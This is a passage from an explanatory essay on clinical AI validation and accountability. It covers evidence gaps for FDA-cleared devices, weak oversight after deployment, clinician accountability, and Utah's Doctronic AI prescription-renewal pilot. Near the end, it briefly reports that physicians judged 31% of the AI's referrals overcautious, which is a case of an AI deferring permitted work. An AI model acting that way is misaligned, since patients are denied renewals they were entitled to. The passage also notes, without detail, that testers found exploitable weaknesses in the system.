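Few AI tools go through all five stages. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Three is very few, even though searches like this miss some studies and software that only measures a bone on an X-ray may not need a trial that counts deaths.

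*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found somewhat more evidence for 36 commercial tools that analyse images of the eye, although seven had no peer-reviewed evidence and eight had only one study. Only 38% of the 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation.

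About a quarter of American hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, but few piloted or monitored them comprehensively, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025).

Human oversight may be weakest after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI projects. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and early testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

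Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live, a stronger claim than the review supports. Projects may have had unreported arrangements, and doctors could presumably still reject individual outputs. Even if the twelve studies were a random sample, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with about one project in five having one. The review does suggest that when doctors notice a tool getting worse, many have no organised way to tell the people who could fix it.

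### Cost, decoration and thin evidence

Adding experts and stages costs money and delays tools that might help patients. The objection about cost is strongest for randomised trials. *AI as an intervention* calls them expensive but still judges AI by whether it improves patients' outcomes. A trial needs about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. No hospital can run a trial that large for every tool, or repeat it after every update.

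Tests of how clinicians use a tool are much cheaper than large trials. Researchers need about 180 planted errors across the two groups to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share that doctors catch, or somewhat more if each doctor sees several. A hospital could run such a test in a few weeks, and should do so before paying for a trial with 27,000 patients. The file format problem in the kidney study shows that a silent trial can also save money, because a full trial of that model would have been a waste.

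Another objection is that companies may consult ethicists only for appearance. An ethicist's name on a project can reassure buyers even if the team ignored everything the ethicist recommended. It helps to ask what the team changed on the ethicist's advice, and whether the ethicist could have stopped the tool from moving to the next stage. Companies can misuse cognitive science in the same way, for example by testing a tool on 12 enthusiastic doctors, without planting any errors for them to catch, and then describing it as "validated with clinicians".

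The most serious objection is that there is little evidence that these experts improve patients' health. No trial appears to have compared AI projects that included ethicists or cognitive scientists with similar projects that didn't. In the kidney study, the repair that made the difference was technical, and a good engineer might have found it without their help. The intervention ensemble framework that McCradden and colleagues propose is also untested.

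The evidence for involving cognitive scientists is stronger than the evidence for involving ethicists, though it is indirect. Cognitive scientists' methods have revealed problems that accuracy tests miss, such as the effect of rare targets. Some of the designs they suggest, such as the traffic light that rated ChatGPT's recommendations, have made doctors more accurate in experiments. Nobody has shown that this work reduces deaths or complications.

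Outcomes can only partly settle whether ethicists should be involved in validation. If a clinic adopts the higher of the two thresholds because its patients prefer it, the clinic will find 70 ill patients instead of 90. In a trial, this would count as a worse detection rate, although the patients may have had good reasons to want fewer false alarms.

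## Who answers for the decision

A clinic that accepts more missed illnesses in return for fewer false alarms will eventually miss a patient's illness. That patient may want an explanation, and perhaps compensation. Being answerable for a decision is separate from being liable for it, as in Watson's distinction. The same person often bears both responsibilities, but a hospital's insurer can pay a patient without anybody explaining what happened.

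### Parsons and Rodman's argument

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, both physicians, argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that accountability is the clinician's lasting role. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and electronic records. Their argument about treatment runs roughly as follows:

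1. Treating a patient means choosing which risks that patient should accept, so it has no single correct answer.
2. Guidelines and trials reflect the patients whom researchers studied. Many real patients have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals, so doctors often have good reason to depart from the standard treatment.
3. Someone must answer for that departure.
4. A person really owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome.
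5. AI can't own a decision, however accurate it becomes.
6. So clinicians must go on reasoning about treatment and answering for it.

In the embolism case, Dr Parker wanted to withhold the standard drug. If she did and the clot grew, the patient's family could ask her why, and she could tell them about the earlier bleeding and the patient's fears.

Parsons and Rodman also think a stake in the outcome changes how people decide. They contrast a clinician who must answer for the result with "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

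This is a claim about psychology, and having a stake can also make decisions worse. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy that protects the doctor more than the patient. The research described earlier found that accountability did little to reduce automation bias. The patient has a larger stake than anyone, which is a reason to let the patient rank the risks.

### Does a human have to decide, or only to answer?

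People often answer for decisions they did not make one by one. A hospital's chief pharmacist may approve a dosing formula that staff apply to thousands of patients. The pharmacist didn't choose any one patient's dose, but can explain why the hospital adopted the formula, which patients it excludes and how staff check the results.

Parsons and Rodman would reply that the person who answers for a decision must have reasoned about it, so a signature alone is not enough. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial had no reasons of their own to give. But this requirement doesn't settle whether the person must reason about each patient or only about the rule.

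Someone who has reasoned only about the rule can answer for ordinary cases, but can't explain why the rule was right for a patient whose circumstances it ignored. A treatment therefore needs more individual reasoning when patients often differ from what the rule assumes, or when the software doesn't reliably recognise those patients and pass them to a person. Parsons and Rodman's argument is very strong for withdrawing life support, where almost everything depends on the individual, and much weaker for renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for years without trouble.

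Requiring a doctor to reason about every case can also harm patients if the doctor makes the decision worse. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes an August 2026 JAMA essay on whether autonomous AI will provide better care than physicians using AI. In the essay, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, health technology executive Neal Khosla and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. They think keeping humans in the loop may ultimately make care worse.

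Two of those three authors work in businesses that could profit from autonomous AI, though this doesn't make them wrong. Their case is most convincing where people agree on what a good result is, such as lower blood pressure without side effects. It doesn't establish which risks a patient should accept. A doctor who checks that the AI's recommendation fits the patient's goals, and then follows it, has still reasoned about the case. So Parsons and Rodman show that a person must answer for treatment and needs reasons of their own, but not that a clinician must decide every case.

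### Blame without control

It is unfair to make people answer for things they could not control. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

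*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, and chose not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

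Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In the BMJ article with the thyroid case, Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar criticism of medicine. They argue that the phrase "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians with little time or attention to spare must catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients, so they end up guaranteeing the safety of systems they did not build. Clinicians missed many planted errors in the experiments on error detection, which suggests that they cannot reliably provide this guarantee.

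According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Nicholson Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where it was developed, but failed at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. No doctor looking at one X-ray and one result could be expected to catch this error. Price also notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data, so doctors often couldn't find out whether a tool had been tested on patients like their own.

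If an endocrinologist knows that a biopsy last month found only benign cells but orders another because the AI flagged the nodule, it is fair to ask the endocrinologist why, because they had the fact and the authority to act on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' charge applies to software faults that show up only across many patients, but it doesn't excuse a clinician who ignores what the patient has just told them.

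### The medical boards' position

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians, adopted guidance that makes physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. Under the guidance, physicians should be able to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation. If they depart from one, they should document the reason and be ready to defend it.

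This is a sensible rule about answerability because it prevents a doctor from using "the computer recommended it" as a complete defence. But it is a poor guide to who should be liable, since a physician can reason carefully about a recommendation and still be misled by a hidden fault. The boards' emphasis probably comes partly from their legal powers, which let them suspend a doctor's licence but don't extend to licensing software companies.

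The Federation does not seem to have changed its position since. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, likewise describes physicians as still responsible for decisions that AI influences, while acknowledging that they can't always see how a system might fail. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price rejects the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician because it describes modern practice poorly.

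The guidance does not bind the states or determine the outcome of lawsuits. In an American malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that a doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused harm. The patient may also be able to sue the hospital for its own negligence or that of its employees, or the developer for a defective product. It is still uncertain how courts will divide responsibility among the doctor, hospital and developer when AI is involved.

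### Duties before anything goes wrong

Arguments about blame usually start after a patient has come to harm. Martin Sand, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Responsibility beyond design* (2022), ask instead what physicians should do beforehand. They call this forward-looking responsibility. Their list of duties includes:

- understanding the range of reasonable outputs, so that an absurd one stands out;
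- being aware of the limits of their own experience and of any decline in their skills;
- monitoring the AI system for a loss of accuracy.

Doctors can carry out the duties on this list. For example, the staff who handled the order for 38½ antibiotic tablets could have recognised that it was outside any reasonable range without knowing how the ordering software worked. The list also makes blame fairer, because a doctor who has met these duties may still miss an error without having done anything wrong.

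One doctor is poorly placed to monitor a tool's accuracy, though. Suppose the tool's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and a doctor sees 40 of its outputs a month. The expected number of errors rises from 0.8 to 1.6 a month, and even a doctor who caught every error could easily put the rise down to chance. A hospital that collects results from 100 such doctors would expect a rise from 80 errors a month to 160. Doctors should therefore report outputs that look wrong, and the hospital should count these reports and act on them.

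### Relying less on the individual clinician

Price wants to change what hospitals and regulators expect of clinicians. In the short term, he proposes giving clinicians in the loop clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. He told Michigan Law, his law school's news service, that whoever puts a human in the loop must identify what they expect that person to do.

In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate some AI systems as independent tools for places with little medical expertise. Developers would test them with minimal help from clinicians, and experts would later audit random samples. He wants this to improve access to care as well as safety. If a clinic with no eye specialist buys a tool that can do a specialist's work, but a specialist has to check every answer, the clinic still needs a specialist. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system described earlier, already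 works without such a check.

Abulibdeh and colleagues' Lancet article goes further in moving responsibility to organisations. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that people who contribute to an unjust system share responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is to blame for a particular harm. According to the summary on the health forum HIFA, Abulibdeh and colleagues think current rules place responsibility on individuals and hide the part institutions play. They propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI.

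There is a good economic argument for institutional liability. Suppose that hiring a second person to read scans would cost a hospital $200,000 a year and prevent ten injuries that would each lead to a $50,000 claim. If the doctors' own insurers pay the claims, the hospital saves $200,000 by not hiring anyone. If the hospital pays them, it saves $300,000 by hiring the second reader. The hospital also chooses the software and sets the workload, so it can prevent errors in ways that a single doctor can't.

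However, the incentive created by institutional liability only covers injuries that lead to claims, and many patients never learn that AI contributed to their care. Hospitals might also avoid useful tools for fear of lawsuits. A hospital could also pay a settlement on condition that the patient keeps quiet, without anyone answering for the decision. Institutional liability therefore also needs a rule that a named person explains the decision to the patient.

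Giving a community board the power to suspend a system would help people who bear the system's risks but have no say in buying it. That power would need limits, because the board could stop a tool after one shocking error even if the tool had prevented many less visible ones. Whoever sets up the board would have to decide who sits on it, what evidence it can demand and how quickly a hospital can appeal.

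### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Most of these proposals assume that a clinician is involved in the decision. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions and is eventually meant to do so without a clinician reviewing each case. State and federal law don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

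*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the rules for an AI service that renews prescriptions. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The service went live in January 2026. The AI may renew about 190 common drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

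Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The AI compares this with a national prescription database, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement sets out three phases of checks:

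| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5% to 10%, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI referred |

Other accounts differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, which would be a far weaker check than the agreement requires.

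The difference matters because 250 patients is a small number for about 190 drugs. If none of the 250 came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

#### Early results

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

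Of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would want more information in about 65, and neither physician would approve about 22. The 97% approval rate is somewhat inflated, because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned and so could only raise the rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

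If phase three had the same rate of disagreement, a 10% sample would include only about two of those 22 renewals. The other 20 patients would get their drugs without a physician seeing the case. Many would be fine, since wanting another blood test doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous. Sampling like this, which is close to what Price proposes, can show that a system is getting worse, but it can't do much for an individual patient whom the AI has misjudged.

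Ordinary renewals are often not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering clinicians work through queues of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the memorandum also acknowledges that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness. The prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected but not, for example, whether their kidneys are failing. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, partly because around a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

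#### Who would answer for a bad renewal?

Suppose that in phase three the AI renews chlorthalidone, a diuretic, for a woman whose potassium has fallen dangerously low. She has no symptoms that she recognises, and the AI has no recent blood test. Several people and organisations had some part in the renewal:

| Who | What they decided | What they could explain to her |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor who first prescribed the drug | That she should start it | Why it suited her at the time |
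| The physician named on the renewal | Perhaps nothing about her case | How the programme works |
| The pharmacist | To dispense it without raising a query | Why nothing looked wrong |
| Doctronic | What the AI asks, and when it must refer a patient | Why it renewed the drug without a blood test |
| The state's AI office | Which drugs to allow, and with what safeguards | Why it accepted that risk |

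The named physician could easily become the moral crumple zone. Parsons and Rodman's argument implies that this physician doesn't really own the decision, having never reasoned about it. Utah's licensing division recognises part of the problem in the agreement, where it promises not to discipline a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This is a clear exception to the medical boards' position that physicians are ultimately responsible, but it doesn't cover lawsuits.

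Doctronic is the best candidate to answer for the decision, because it designed the questions and the rules for referral. The agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies from the company. Yet Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". The office also proposed requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, which might prevent this injury.

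The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot, but these terms do not settle how a court would rule. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient would be compensated, but a patient who wants to know why the AI renewed the drug needs someone at the company to explain it. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point for review, which makes an explanation possible, but it doesn't name the person who must talk to the patient.

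#### Who can stop it?

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the system's immediate suspension in a letter listing 11 board members. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and that every refill requires a clinical reassessment because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The response also notes that the board is advisory. The AI office can end the pilot at any time, but the board can't.

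On safety alone, the refusal was reasonable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. It also acknowledges that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. That reason for refusing would not apply in phase three, when physicians would not review most renewals.

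The board isn't the kind of community authority that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose, either. All 11 members named in the letter are physicians or physician assistants, whose professions have an interest in keeping control of prescriptions. A body with the power to suspend the pilot would need patients on it, including some who struggle to get an appointment. The AI office has a different conflict of interest, because it approved the pilot and would have to admit a mistake to stop it. Since the dispute, the office and the board have set up a joint working group.

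#### The pilot now

Around August 2026, the pilot was still in phase one. Physicians were approving every renewal, so Utah had not yet tested care without individual review. By October, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined the wider experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Legion's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

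Mello has warned that a state that accepts one limited use of AI can soon end up with much more than it planned. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician Eric Bressman calls for common standards to license AI systems that work like clinicians. Licensing is one of the long-term models Utah is considering. It would allow the state to withdraw a company's licence, as a medical board can withdraw a doctor's.

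Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach before physicians stop checking every renewal. Before it grants any licence, the state could publish such a score and name the official who decides whether Doctronic has met it. If a patient later came to harm in phase three, that official could at least explain why Utah had thought the AI was ready.
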